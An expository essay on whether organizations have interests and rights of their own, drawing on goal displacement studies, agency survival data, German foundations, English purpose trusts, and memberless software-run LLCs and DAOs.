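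Kendy Hess accepts that companies are rational agents with a first-person perspective, but denies that they have moral claims of their own. She says, in a passage Silver quotes, that a company can desire resources but "cannot feel hunger when it fails to acquire them". She thinks people have rights because they are vulnerable to experiences like hunger and humiliation. Her position is coherent if she can explain why a rational agent with a first-person perspective has no experiences.

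If companies did have interests, Silver's conclusion would change less than one might expect. They may have no interest in continuing to exist, since some readily agree to a takeover and break-up at the right price. They may have a stronger interest in the security of their assets, which the law already protects. He leaves open whether they have an interest in voting.

Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, argue that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have moral status. Under some moral theories, a group that is not an agent, such as a linguistic minority with no means of making decisions, could have moral status, while a group that is an agent could lack it. In their view, the substantive claims of a moral theory determine which groups have rights and on what conditions, so facts about what companies are cannot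 on their own establish whether companies have rights.

Silver can accept much of this, because he relies on theories of moral status as well as the claim that companies are agents. But it limits what the warehouse vote can show. A Kantian might see a company that reasons for itself and so deserves respect, while a hedonist will see three people following a voting rule. Someone who thinks the company is worse off if the warehouse fails must still decide how much this matters. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. For a value individualist such as Raz, the harm would matter only because of its effects on people.

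## Goal displacement and self-perpetuation in organizations

Silver doubted that companies have much interest in continuing to exist, since some readily agree to a takeover and break-up. Other organizations carry on long after they have achieved their founders' aim or failed to achieve it. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organization's survival or its procedures replace its original aim. A defender of the own-interest account could treat this as evidence, because an organization that sacrifices its purpose to survive appears to have an interest of its own in surviving.

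### How means become ends

The classic account comes from Robert Michels, a sociologist who had belonged to the German and Italian socialist parties. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties* (1911), Michels argues that a few leaders come to rule every large organization. Miński (2017) notes in *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji* that American scholars also credit Michels with discovering goal displacement.

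The process begins with size, because ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every question and so must appoint delegates. At first they keep the delegates under close control. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a representative could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. As the work becomes more technical, members hand it over to salaried officials, who soon know more about it than anyone who might replace them. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a disagreement with ordinary members about the general strike, and all but three won re-election.

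The officials also come to depend on the organization. Someone who has run a union office for ten years may no longer be able to do his old job and has got used to a different life. Of the 141 students Michels counted at the German party's training school, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it straight after the course, and 40 had to return to manual labour. People who earn their living from the party have good reason to avoid a campaign that might lead the government to dissolve it. Elsewhere in the book, Michels wrote that organization in this way turns from a means into an end.

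The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" that bureaucracies lead their staff to value rules for their own sake. An office can work only if its staff apply the rules reliably, so it rewards them for doing so with promotions and pensions. They then apply the rules even when this defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who was refused American citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, even though he had spent part of that time flying for Admiral Byrd's American expedition in Antarctica.

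Merton's process can occur even if no one cares whether the organization survives. The officials could have applied the residence rule just as strictly in an office that was about to close. Michels's process does lead to efforts to keep the party going, but he explains them mainly by the officials' own needs, so his work is weak evidence that the party has needs of its own.

### Dams, pensions and polio

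Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) draws on fieldwork from 1942 and 1943 at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. The agency had powerful opponents, including private electricity companies. It left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the better-off farmers. Selznick called this cooptation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. The farm lobby then defended the agency in Washington. In return, the agency's agricultural staff sided with the lobby against a rival federal body that helped poor farmers, and the agency dropped plans to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

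The agency thus gave up some of its aims to protect itself. But its directors wanted it to survive largely so that it could carry out its electricity programme, one of the purposes Congress had created it for. Survival was a means to that purpose and had not replaced it.

The Townsend movement is a purer example. Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who retired and spent the money within the month. History News Network reports that his eight letters on pensions, published in a Long Beach newspaper between September 1933 and February 1934, started a social movement. Townsend, his brother and an estate agent, Robert Earle Clements, then set up a company to promote the plan. The plan lost much of its appeal after Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and the economy later recovered.

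In 1955 Messinger examined what became of the Townsend organization after its pension movement had declined. By the early 1950s it had lost nearly all its members. Its leaders put more and more effort into selling products such as vitamins under the Townsend name, and clubs that had met to campaign for pensions now met to play cards. Messinger concluded that the leaders' main concern had shifted from pensions to keeping the organization going, even at the expense of its mission, which is goal displacement in the full sense. However, the leaders needed the income and the elderly members presumably enjoyed the card parties, so their own aims seem to explain what happened.

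The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis faced the opposite problem, because it succeeded. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in January 1938 "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, as quoted in *Marching to a Different Mission*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It raised money through the March of Dimes and helped pay for the vaccine licensed in the United States in 1955. In 1957, the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the Foundation that concentrated on how volunteers in its local chapters had joined, what they did and how they saw the organization. A 1958 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, also titled *The Volunteers*, singles out Sills's discussion of what happens to an organization that has fulfilled its function.

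Sills found that many volunteers valued the Foundation for more than its work on polio, and he thought it could find a new purpose, a process he called the succession of goals. Soon afterwards, the Foundation extended its programme to birth defects and arthritis. Clark, its director of medical care, told newspaper readers about the change in *Help For Millions Of Disabled Comes To America's Doorstep* and cited the Foundation's record on polio as "an impressive precedent". The National Foundation's *NF New Patient Aid Policy* (1959) explained that the Foundation had to change its rules so that its resources would do the most good for everyone the larger programme covered.

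The Foundation had reasons to take up birth defects beyond surviving the loss of its original purpose. It had thousands of trained volunteers and a well-known way of raising money, and children with birth defects needed help. Starting a new charity from nothing would probably have cost more. A volunteer who cared about sick children had good reason to vote for the change even if she did not mind whether the Foundation survived. The same reasoning would apply to the malaria charity in the earlier example once the government had rid the district of the disease. To establish goal displacement here, one would have to show that the Foundation would have taken up new diseases even if another organization could have treated the patients better with the same money.

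Sills's and Messinger's cases are also weak evidence about organizations in general because both involve organizations that still existed when they were studied. Messinger could study the clubs' card parties only because some clubs were still meeting. Sociologists are much less likely to study organizations that quietly disbanded when they lost support or achieved their aim.

### Counting dead agencies

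Political scientists have partly avoided this problem by counting government agencies. Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies within the main US executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies on the earlier list, 148 (about 85%) still existed fifty years later.

David Lewis, then at the College of William and Mary, reached a very different result. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, he looked at 426 administrative agencies that the United States had established since 1946 and found that 251 (59%) had ceased to exist by 1997.

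Part of the difference comes from Kaufman's use of two lists. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither, so his method misses many short-lived bodies, including those that existed only during the New Deal or the Second World War. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he could count these closures. He also included bodies outside the main departments.

The agencies on Kaufman's first list had also already survived for some time, many of them for decades. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, which covers 1946 to 1997, that the risk of politicians closing an agency peaks about five years after it starts work. A study that begins with established agencies therefore leaves out the years when most of them were at greatest risk of closure.

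Lewis and Kaufman also count different things as deaths. Many of the agencies Lewis counted as dead had passed their work on to another body. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, was absorbed into the new Economic Policy Board a year later. Kaufman was more willing to treat a reorganized agency as the same one. The polio foundation kept its legal identity and changed its aim, while the Council's work continued after the Council had gone. This difference matters for the question of interests as well as for the statistics, because anyone who thinks survival is good for an organization has to decide whether surviving means keeping its legal identity or having its work continue.

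Kaufman's figures show that a certain kind of agency rarely closed, and Lewis's show that newer agencies often did. Neither count records whether an agency tried to stay open. An agency could last for fifty years because its staff lobbied well or because Congress paid it no attention.

### From survival to interests

The argument from these studies to organizational interests can be put in four steps:

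1. The organization acts to keep itself in existence.
2. No member's aims explain why it does so.
3. Therefore survival is a goal of the organization itself.
4. Therefore survival is good for the organization.

The claim that no member's aims explain an organization's behaviour is too weak to show that the organization has interests of its own, because employees usually are not members and their aims could explain it. Suppose a charity with 20 employees has eradicated the disease it was fighting and has 600,000 euros left. It could pay off the staff and give the rest to a hospital, but the director proposes a campaign against another disease. The donors may not care whether the charity continues, but the director and her staff want to keep their jobs. The claim therefore has to cover the aims of everyone involved.

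The career explanation is testable. If it is right, the director's enthusiasm for the new campaign should fade when the hospital offers the whole team equivalent jobs. If the staff accept the offer and recommend closing the charity, their careers were probably what had kept it going. If they decline, they may believe in the new campaign or be attached to the charity itself, but those would also be the staff's own aims.

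Selection can also make organizations look determined to survive when none of them is trying to. Imagine 100 new organizations. Half are fragile, with a 20% chance of closing each year, and half are durable, with a 1% chance, perhaps because they own their buildings. In the first year, about 10.5 of the 100 will close. After twenty years, on average, about 41 of the durable organizations and fewer than one of the fragile ones will remain. The closure rate among the survivors will then be about 1.3% a year, an eighth of what it was at the start. An observer who arrived at that point would see a tenacious group, although no organization had changed its behaviour or done anything to stay open. The model is too simple to produce the peak at five years that Carpenter found, but it shows how old organizations can have a low closure rate without wanting anything.

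Legal inertia has a similar effect. Many agencies exist under a statute, so closing one requires a legislature to find the time and votes for a new law. Carpenter found that agencies were less likely to close when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, as one would expect if survival depends partly on how hard it is for politicians to agree. They were also less likely to close when the budget deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency can itself be costly. This finding is more surprising, since politicians who are short of money might be expected to cut agencies first.

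More recent research casts further doubt on the idea that organizations survive because they try to. Among 142 independent federal agencies, those that adapted proactively were more likely to close than others, while resisting change did not significantly improve an agency's chances of survival. The number of similar agencies also mattered, presumably because they compete for the same resources. Adapting may not have caused the closures, since agencies in trouble may be the ones that adapt most. Still, the results make it hard to infer from an agency's long life that it pursued survival well, or at all.

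None of these explanations rules out a goal of survival, since an organization could have one and also benefit from loyal staff and slow legislators. But such a goal is an extra assumption, and the evidence so far can be explained without it.

The claim about people's aims also does not establish that survival is the organization's goal, because those aims may explain why an organization survives even when nobody aims at its survival. Perhaps nobody in a Townsend club wanted it to survive for its own sake. One member may have come for the cards, another for the company, and the secretary for a small fee. Their separate aims could still keep the club going, much as drivers who all want to get home can cause a traffic jam that none of them wants.

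The final step goes from the claim that an organization has a goal to the claim that achieving it is good for the organization. This step holds on the simple desire theory, but a hedonist who thinks that pleasure has to be felt will reject it, even for an organization that tries hard to survive.

### Tendency, function, goal and interest

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together four things that can occur separately.

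| | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Something that regularly happens to a thing or that it regularly does | Organizations that have lasted twenty years seldom close in the next one |
| Function | An effect that helps to maintain a larger system | A ceremony strengthens the ties between the people who attend it |
| Goal | An outcome that an agent works towards, changing its methods when they fail | A club's committee opens a bar when subscriptions fall, and rents out the hall when the bar loses money |
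| Interest | Something that makes its bearer better or worse off | A child has an interest in a vaccination that she does not want |

Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, warned sociologists against confusing a function with a motive, because the two vary independently. His best-known example is a Hopi rain ceremony. The ceremony does not bring the rain its participants want, but it may strengthen the group's identity by gathering its scattered members for a common activity. Merton used the term "latent function" for effects like this, which the participants neither intend nor recognize.

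The Townsend card parties may have had a function of the same kind. They held the clubs together, but it does not follow that the players or the clubs were trying to do so. The only way to find out would be to see what people did when the parties stopped working. If the leaders replaced them with dances, then excursions, then cheap insurance, always choosing whatever kept up attendance, survival would look more like a goal. It would still be the leaders' goal unless there was a reason to attribute it to the organization.

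The vaccination in the table shows that an interest does not require a goal, and the robot vacuum cleaner suggests that something can pursue a goal without having interests. If organizations are like the vacuum cleaner in this respect, even perfect evidence that they aim to survive would not show that closing them harms them.

### Survival that nobody wants

The best evidence that an organization has a goal of its own would be a case in which it pursued survival against the wishes of its staff, owners and beneficiaries. None of the classic studies describes such a case. The directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority wanted it to survive, and the leaders of the Townsend organization and many of the Foundation's volunteers wanted the same for theirs.

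A vote like the one on the warehouse could produce something close to this. Suppose a charity will carry on only if people still need its services, it has enough money and it can find competent staff, and its three directors vote on each condition separately. If each director doubts a different condition, each condition passes two to one, and the charity carries on although all three think it should close. Suppose also that the employees have better offers elsewhere and the people the charity helps would rather have its money.

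This charity would continue even though everybody wanted it to stop, but survival is not really its goal. Under the same procedure, it would have closed if two of the directors had doubted that there was enough money, even if everyone had wanted it to continue. The vote shows at most that the charity has its own judgments about need, money and staff, and that its goal is to help people as long as certain conditions hold.

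For a more convincing case, the charity would have to keep finding new ways to survive as its circumstances changed. It might, for example, turn down a merger that would serve its patients better and then, when its income fell, drop the patients who cost most. This would have to continue after new directors and staff had replaced the old ones, and the people involved at each point would have to prefer that it close.

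Even then, a researcher would have to rule out other explanations. Each director might wrongly believe that the others wanted to continue and be too polite to suggest closing. The researcher could test this by interviewing the directors in private and then telling them what the others had said. If they promptly wound the charity up, its survival had depended on a misunderstanding. The rules might also forbid closure because the founder had wanted the charity to last for ever. Her aim would then explain its survival, even if she was dead.

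Suppose researchers ruled all this out and the charity still kept itself going until its directors asked a court to wind it up. People would probably disagree about whether the charity itself had lost anything, as they do about the choir that disbanded, although the choir had not been trying to survive.

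## Foundations and purpose trusts

The singers who disbanded their choir could share out its savings because they were its members. A founder who wants to prevent this can commit her money to a purpose instead of a group of people. In a civil-law country she would usually set up a foundation. According to von Hippel (2012), common-law countries have no direct equivalent, though trusts and charitable companies can sometimes serve the same function.

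### The German foundation

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts und zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2021) rewrote the German Civil Code's rules on foundations. Section 80 now defines a foundation as a legal person that has no members and holds assets for the lasting and sustained fulfilment of a purpose set by its founder. According to the Hessischer Landtag (2022), Hesse's state parliament, the new rules took effect on 1 July 2023.

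Suppose Elsa has 2 million euros and wants to set up a foundation to preserve an old water mill. She writes a charter that states the foundation's purpose, name and seat and how to form its board, and she dedicates the money to that purpose. The state authority must recognize the foundation if the charter meets the legal requirements, the purpose seems sure to be fulfilled over the long term, and the foundation would not endanger the common good. Elsa can change her mind until the authority recognizes the foundation. After that she owes it the 2 million euros, so its first claim may be against its founder, just as the first claim of Dana's company was against Dana.

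The board runs the foundation and represents it in court. The board may use the assets only for the foundation's purpose, and it must normally preserve the endowment and spend only the income. If the 2 million euros earn 3% a year, the board has 60,000 euros a year for the mill.

A foundation has no shareholders who can vote out its board, as a company does, so the state authority supervises the board. Both the board and the authority must follow the will that the founder expressed when setting up the foundation or, failing that, the founder's presumed will. The authority can appoint temporary board members in an emergency, and the board needs its approval to amend the charter or dissolve the foundation.

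The purpose must also go beyond the foundation itself. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts* (2021), the federal government explained that a foundation may not exist solely to preserve its own assets, though it may exist to restore and maintain a particular building. A founder therefore cannot create a foundation whose only aim is its own survival, although a board may later start to run it that way.

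### Why English law wants a beneficiary

Under a trust, a trustee owns property but must use it for other people or for a purpose. A trust is usually not a legal person. Suppose Elsa's English cousin Ralph leaves money to a trustee for the upkeep of a windmill, and the trustee pays a builder who never turns up. The trustee can sue the builder, but it is unclear who could sue the trustee if he neglected the windmill.

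English courts have asked this question since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). A woman left property to the bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. Sir William Grant held that the trust failed, because "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." If no court could control what the bishop did with the property, he would in effect own it. Charitable trusts escape this rule because the Attorney General can enforce them. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* describes this arrangement as perhaps somewhat artificial.

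In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), trustees held nearly all the shares in the company that published *The Observer*, for purposes that included promoting understanding between nations and protecting the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh declared the trust void because it had no beneficiary who could enforce it and its terms were too uncertain (Morris, 2020, *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*). A German founder with similar aims might well have been able to set up a foundation.

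The courts have allowed a few exceptions. In 1842 a court upheld a gift of £50 a year for the upkeep of the testator's favourite black mare, because the person who would inherit the rest of the estate could enforce it. Morris cites L. McKay's objection that such an heir has no real incentive to enforce the gift, since he keeps any money not spent on the mare. The Court of Appeal later refused to extend these exceptions, which one judge called "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant".

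*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) relaxed the rule. In 1936 a manufacturing company in Cheltenham had put land in trust as a sports ground, mainly for its employees, who paid twopence a week to use it. Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust because it directly or indirectly benefited identifiable people, who could enforce it in court. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 7 Bonus material* explains the decision by distinguishing a beneficiary's role as owner of the property from her role as enforcer of the trust. The employees could enforce the trust even though they owned no share of the land.

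Morris thinks the judge was wrong to let them, because only the court and people with a beneficial interest in the property should be able to enforce a trust. But an employee who has lost her tennis court seems to have a better reason to sue than an heir who gains if a horse isn't fed. The decision does not help Ralph, though, if nobody uses his windmill.

### Appointed enforcers

The legal scholar David Hayton has argued that somebody must be able to enforce a trust, but that this person need not benefit from it. The Cayman Islands adopted a similar idea in the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law 1997, which gave STAR trusts their name. A STAR trust can be for people, for purposes or for both, and the purposes need not be charitable. Only an enforcer, whom the person setting up the trust usually appoints, can take the trustee to court. The people the trust benefits cannot do so unless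 they are also enforcers. Someone could therefore leave money to a Cayman trustee and appoint their solicitor as the enforcer.

Morris objects that an enforcer might neglect the job or conspire with the trustee to steal the money. A second enforcer could watch the first, but then someone would have to watch the second. He also cites Kelvin Low, who asks why we shouldn't simply make the enforcer a trustee if the enforcer is more reliable than the trustee. Another worry is that such trusts can keep property out of creditors' reach. Lionel Smith describes the result, in economic terms, as "a fund of property that is unowned".

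Neglect is a risk whenever the person supervising has nothing to lose, which is also true of the Attorney General and the German authorities. An ordinary beneficiary will probably be more vigilant because her own money is at stake. That is a reason to prefer her as an enforcer, but it doesn't show that only a beneficiary can enforce.

| | Who owns the assets | Who can enforce the purpose or trust | Who has to benefit |
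|---|---|---|---|
| German foundation | The foundation | The state authority | Nobody |
| Ordinary private trust | The trustee | The beneficiaries | The beneficiaries |
| English charitable trust | The trustee | The Attorney General | The public |
| Trust like the one in *Re Denley* | The trustee | The people it benefits | Identifiable people |
| STAR trust for a purpose | The trustee | The enforcer | Nobody |

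STAR trusts separate control from benefit, which is a problem for both theories of claim-rights. If the trust is only for a windmill, no one benefits from the trustee's duty in the way the interest theory requires. The enforcer is a better candidate for right-holder under the will theory, but he normally has to use his powers to see that the trustee carries out the trust, so he isn't free to release the trustee as Ali could release Maria from her debt. Perhaps the trustee's duty is owed to nobody in particular, like a rich person's duty to give to charity.

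Purpose trusts are less of a problem for the proxy account than foundations are. If a builder breaches a contract for work on a mill held in a purpose trust, the trustee, who is a human being or a company, holds the claim in his own name. Elsa's mill belongs to a foundation, so the claim would belong to a legal person that has no members.

### A company with no human owner

Foundations can also own companies. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and later gave it his stake in the optical firm he had helped build. Abbe died in 1905, and the foundation is now the sole shareholder of Carl Zeiss AG, which employs more than 40,000 people.

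Suppose a supplier's breach of contract costs Carl Zeiss AG 100,000 euros. The chain of owners ends at the foundation, which has no savers behind it as the pension fund did. The foundation funds research, so a scientist may miss out on a grant because of the breach, but she is not a member of any organization in the chain.

On the strict proxy account, nothing then justifies Carl Zeiss AG's claim to the 100,000 euros. The result is even odder for Carl Zeiss Meditec, a listed medical equipment maker of which Carl Zeiss AG owns about 59%. If Meditec suffers the same loss, the interests of human investors can justify at most about 41,000 euros of its claim, and nothing justifies the remaining 59,000 or so. It is hard to believe that a supplier has less reason to pay a company because a foundation is among its owners.

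A strict proxy theorist could reply that contract law needs one rule for all companies, and that most companies have human members, either directly or through other companies. This is a sensible reason for courts not to make exceptions. But it implies that Carl Zeiss AG has its rights for the sake of other companies' shareholders, who are outsiders to it.

### A mill that nobody visits

If a foundation's rights cannot rest on the interests of members, they might rest on those of its founder, its beneficiaries, the public or the foundation itself. Suppose Elsa has been dead for sixty years, the road to the mill has closed, and nobody visits any more. A roofer takes 40,000 euros from the foundation in advance and does no work. The foundation can sue him, but it is not obvious who would be worse off if it could not.

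Elsa wanted the mill to survive, and on the simple desire-satisfaction theory it does not matter that she will never know whether it does. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that events after a person's death can defeat interests she had while alive, and that they harm her as she was then. If he was right, the missing roof harms Elsa. Someone who thinks the dead cannot be harmed might appeal instead to living founders, who would probably give less if they expected the law to abandon their plans when they died. But these founders need only a law that is generally reliable, and the fate of one mill hardly affects them.

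The mill has no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense, and no one has a right to anything from Elsa's foundation. A scholarship foundation, by contrast, has students who depend on it, and when a foundation merges with another, the reformed Code protects people who have a right to payments under its charter.

The public's interest is also a weak explanation. The authority must refuse to recognize a foundation that would endanger the common good, but a private foundation does not have to benefit the public. The Code does not let the authority redirect the 2 million euros to a hospital just because many people might prefer that, as long as the foundation can still maintain the mill. The public does benefit when roofers keep their contracts, but this would justify any customer's claim and has nothing to do with the mill.

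The best evidence that the foundation has an interest of its own is the rule that a board member does not breach her duty if she could reasonably believe, on adequate information, that she was acting for the good of the foundation. But German law uses almost the same formula for company directors, and a legalist can treat it as a standard for judging decisions. The board may spend money only on preserving the mill, so the good of this foundation can hardly consist in anything else. Without the roof, the mill is in worse condition, but whether the foundation itself is worse off depends on one's theory of well-being.

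### An obsolete purpose

Suppose that in 1900 a factory owner endowed a foundation to support his city's retired lamplighters, and none are left. The Code allows a new purpose when a foundation can no longer fulfil the old one on a lasting basis, if it seems able to fulfil the new one. The board normally makes the change with the authority's approval. If the change is necessary and the board does not act in time, the authority can amend the charter itself. Suppose the authority decides that the foundation should pay to train electricians.

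Beneficiaries' interests cannot explain this choice. The lamplighters are dead, and the electricians became beneficiaries only because the authority chose them. Before that, every other group in the city had an equal claim to be considered.

The public has an interest in the money being used, but adding it to the state budget might serve the public just as well. The Code treats giving the money to the state as a last resort. The board should dissolve a foundation only if no amendment to the charter can save it. Even then, the assets go to the state treasury (or another public body that state law designates) only if neither the charter nor a body it authorizes has named another recipient.

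The preference for amendment over closure may reflect the founder's wishes rather than the foundation's own interest in survival, since the factory owner would presumably have preferred his money to help other workers in the city than to go to the treasury. And if a foundation does well by achieving its purpose, replacing the purpose changes what counts as doing well. This seems to benefit the foundation no more than Dana's company benefits from her resolution that it should want only what it already has.

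The authority must be guided by the founder's will, but he never considered what should happen when the lamplighters were gone, so it must work out what he would have wanted. When the government explained to the Bundestag how authorities should complete a charter that a dead founder had left unfinished, it said that a founder's presumed will is whatever accords with the foundation's interest. This definition would be circular as a guide to replacing a purpose, because the foundation's interest depends on its purpose.

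The authority can avoid the circle by asking why the factory owner cared about lamplighters. If he admired them for keeping the streets lit, electricians are a reasonable choice. If he pitied old people who had worked outdoors at night for low wages, retired street cleaners would be a better one. The founder's reasons are therefore the most helpful guide in this case, although they do not show that he can still gain or lose anything.

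### Founders and beneficiaries in place of members

These cases refute the strict proxy account. When the government drafted the reform, it counted 26,200 existing foundations that would have to register. None has members, but a roofer paid by a foundation owes it a roof just as he would owe one to Anna and Bruno's company.

A proxy theorist can respond by replacing members with founders and beneficiaries, as German constitutional lawyers have done when looking for the people behind a foundation. This revision is reasonable, since Anna and Bruno's interests presumably mattered because they stood to gain or lose, as students with scholarships also do. The revised account would also cover an organization run by software, as long as it had a founder or beneficiaries.

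But the revision has problems. The tool version fits only a living founder, because beneficiaries usually do not control a foundation. For the mill, the account has to rely on the interests of Elsa, who died sixty years ago. A proxy theorist who thinks the dead have no interests would have to base the claim against the roofer on the general usefulness of enforcing contracts, which benefits people who have never heard of Elsa or her mill.

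## Ownerless companies and decentralized autonomous organizations

A foundation has no members but still has a board. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, Dan-Cohen imagined an organization that loses its managers as well. As Reyes retells the story, Rupert Personless and several partners set up the Personless Corporation to make small widgets. It hires workers, opens factories and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take over. The corporation then buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and gives the managers' powers to computers.

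Very little changes legally when a corporation becomes ownerless. It can still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it must still meet its contractual obligations. It also still gives money to local charities and supports political candidates whose policies suit its business.

Dan-Cohen concluded that an "intelligent machine" may be a better metaphor for a corporation than a person, even when the corporation still has staff. In his view, the metaphor of a person lets us treat an organization like an individual without looking at how it works. His story of a corporation that buys back all its own shares is weaker evidence about the law, because he stipulated that the corporation would keep its legal status. Someone who thinks the corporation's rights always depended on its shareholders could say that a court should have intervened when it bought back the last share.

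In 2011 Pollman called the metaphor of the Personless Corporation implausible because it describes a corporation with no human involvement. Reyes thinks that blockchains and machine learning now make something close to one possible.

### The zero-member company

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing law already allows such an entity. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners are called members. An LLC's internal rules come mainly from a private contract, the operating agreement, so its founders have more freedom than those of a traditional corporation.

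In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) defends a four-step technique. Suppose Nora has written a program that rents storage space from data centres and resells it to customers online.

1. Nora files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. She transfers the program, and any computers it needs, to the LLC.
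4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

When a customer orders storage, the operating agreement makes the program's acceptance count as the company's, much as a director's signature normally does. The program does not have to be intelligent, as long as someone can prove its output to a court. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, Bayern says that even a dog could control an LLC if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. The company needs a way to respond to lawsuits, or it will lose them by default. Nora could hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company.

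Bayern claims only that such a company could do basic legal things, such as own property, make contracts and sue. He treats its constitutional rights as a separate question. A legalist should find his claim easy to accept, since the technique needs only a registered name, a set of rules and a way of attributing acts to the company.

### Ninety days without a member

The main legal difficulty is Nora's withdrawal. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement may change or remove. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides, so Nora's agreement could try to replace 180 days with 900 years.

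Bayern's argument seems stronger for the uniform act than for the New York statute, which provides this period so that the last member's representative can agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. The period seems intended more for finding a replacement than for letting the company operate without members, and a judge might well object if it lasted 900 years.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let the company continue once Nora was gone. According to Bayern, Scherer relies partly on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer thinks an LLC stops being one when it has no members. Bayern replies that the same statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members, so the definition cannot mean that losing them ends the LLC. Virginia even lets people form an LLC before it has any members, and sets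 no default limit on how long it may remain without them.

Lawyers use such provisions to create "shelf" companies, which they keep without an owner until a client needs one. Bayern accepts that these differ from Nora's company, which is meant never to have an owner again, but points out that an argument based on the definition of an LLC would rule out both.

Scherer also thinks that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern asks what they would do about it in practice. He imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and go to court. It is unclear what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, and it would be unfair to return the house to the seller while letting her keep the money.

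This is a good argument against cancelling the sale, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the company to wind up. The company would then sell the house and pay its creditors. Any money left over would normally go to the members, but this company has no members. Bayern suggests that the state might take the house, and it could presumably take the surplus instead. Winding up can take years, and non-members can carry it out, so Bayern thinks a program might run even a dissolved company for some time.

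He adds that the one-person company once looked like an abuse too. By the early twentieth century, German courts had accepted a disguised version in which the second founder was only a straw man, as Fleischer (2023) recounts in *The Menagerie of Organizational Forms in German Company Law*. German legislation openly allowed one-person companies in 1980. Strange structures can thus become accepted in company law, but a one-person company still has an owner who can close it or change its purpose.

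German lawyers have debated companies with no members since 1915. A company can lose its only member by accident, for instance if he dies and leaves it his shares. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues) reports the prevailing view that such a company may exist only for a transitional period before it is dissolved. Critics of permanent memberless companies argue that they would have no functioning body to make decisions, but this argument is weaker if a program can make them. The critics also worry that such companies could be used to evade the law on foundations, which is harder to answer. Elsa's foundation for the mill needed official recognition and remains under state supervision. If she could have registered an ordinary company and then left it, she would have avoided both requirements.

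### Two companies that own each other

If a court requires every LLC to have a member, Nora can form two companies, A and B, with operating agreements that leave decisions to the program. She has each company admit the other as a member and then withdraws from both, so that each is the other's only member and neither has a human member.

American corporation law often stops companies from voting shares in a parent that controls them, because directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically contain no such rule, and Bayern notes that his plan would work even if neither company ever voted. A proxy theorist who tries to trace company A's rights to human members will reach company B, then company A again.

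Nora could also recruit human members and make them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members. Its agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, so eleven refusals can block it, and 20 members have promised to vote against everything. In practice, the members cannot take control from the program. If Nora stayed on as the sole member instead, she could normally rewrite the agreement and take the company's money at any time.

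Bayern thinks only one state has to accept these techniques, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. But in 2019 he cited no court decision upholding a permanently memberless company run by software, and no well-known ruling appears to have settled the question since.

Company registers are unlikely to settle it either. Nora is still a member when she files her paperwork, and the operating agreement is private, so an official could register the LLC without knowing her plans. There could already be companies like hers that nobody has challenged.

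A related claim carries less legal risk. According to the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki in *Algorithmic entities*, legal scholars agree that anyone with the means can legally put an algorithm in control of a company. The company need not be memberless, because an owner who lets a program make every decision still owns the company.

### Organizations run by token holders

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps some of its rules in computer code, usually on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. People who hold its digital tokens vote on matters such as spending and changes to the code. Programs called smart contracts carry out the rules. One might pay a developer automatically once holders of a majority of the tokens have voted for her proposal.

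Calling these organizations "autonomous" can be misleading. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an early investment fund called The DAO that let them divert about a third of its money. The following month, most of the people who ran the underlying Ethereum network adopted a change to the ledger that let investors recover their money. The fund's rules had no procedure for this, but people with enough influence over the network could overrule those rules.

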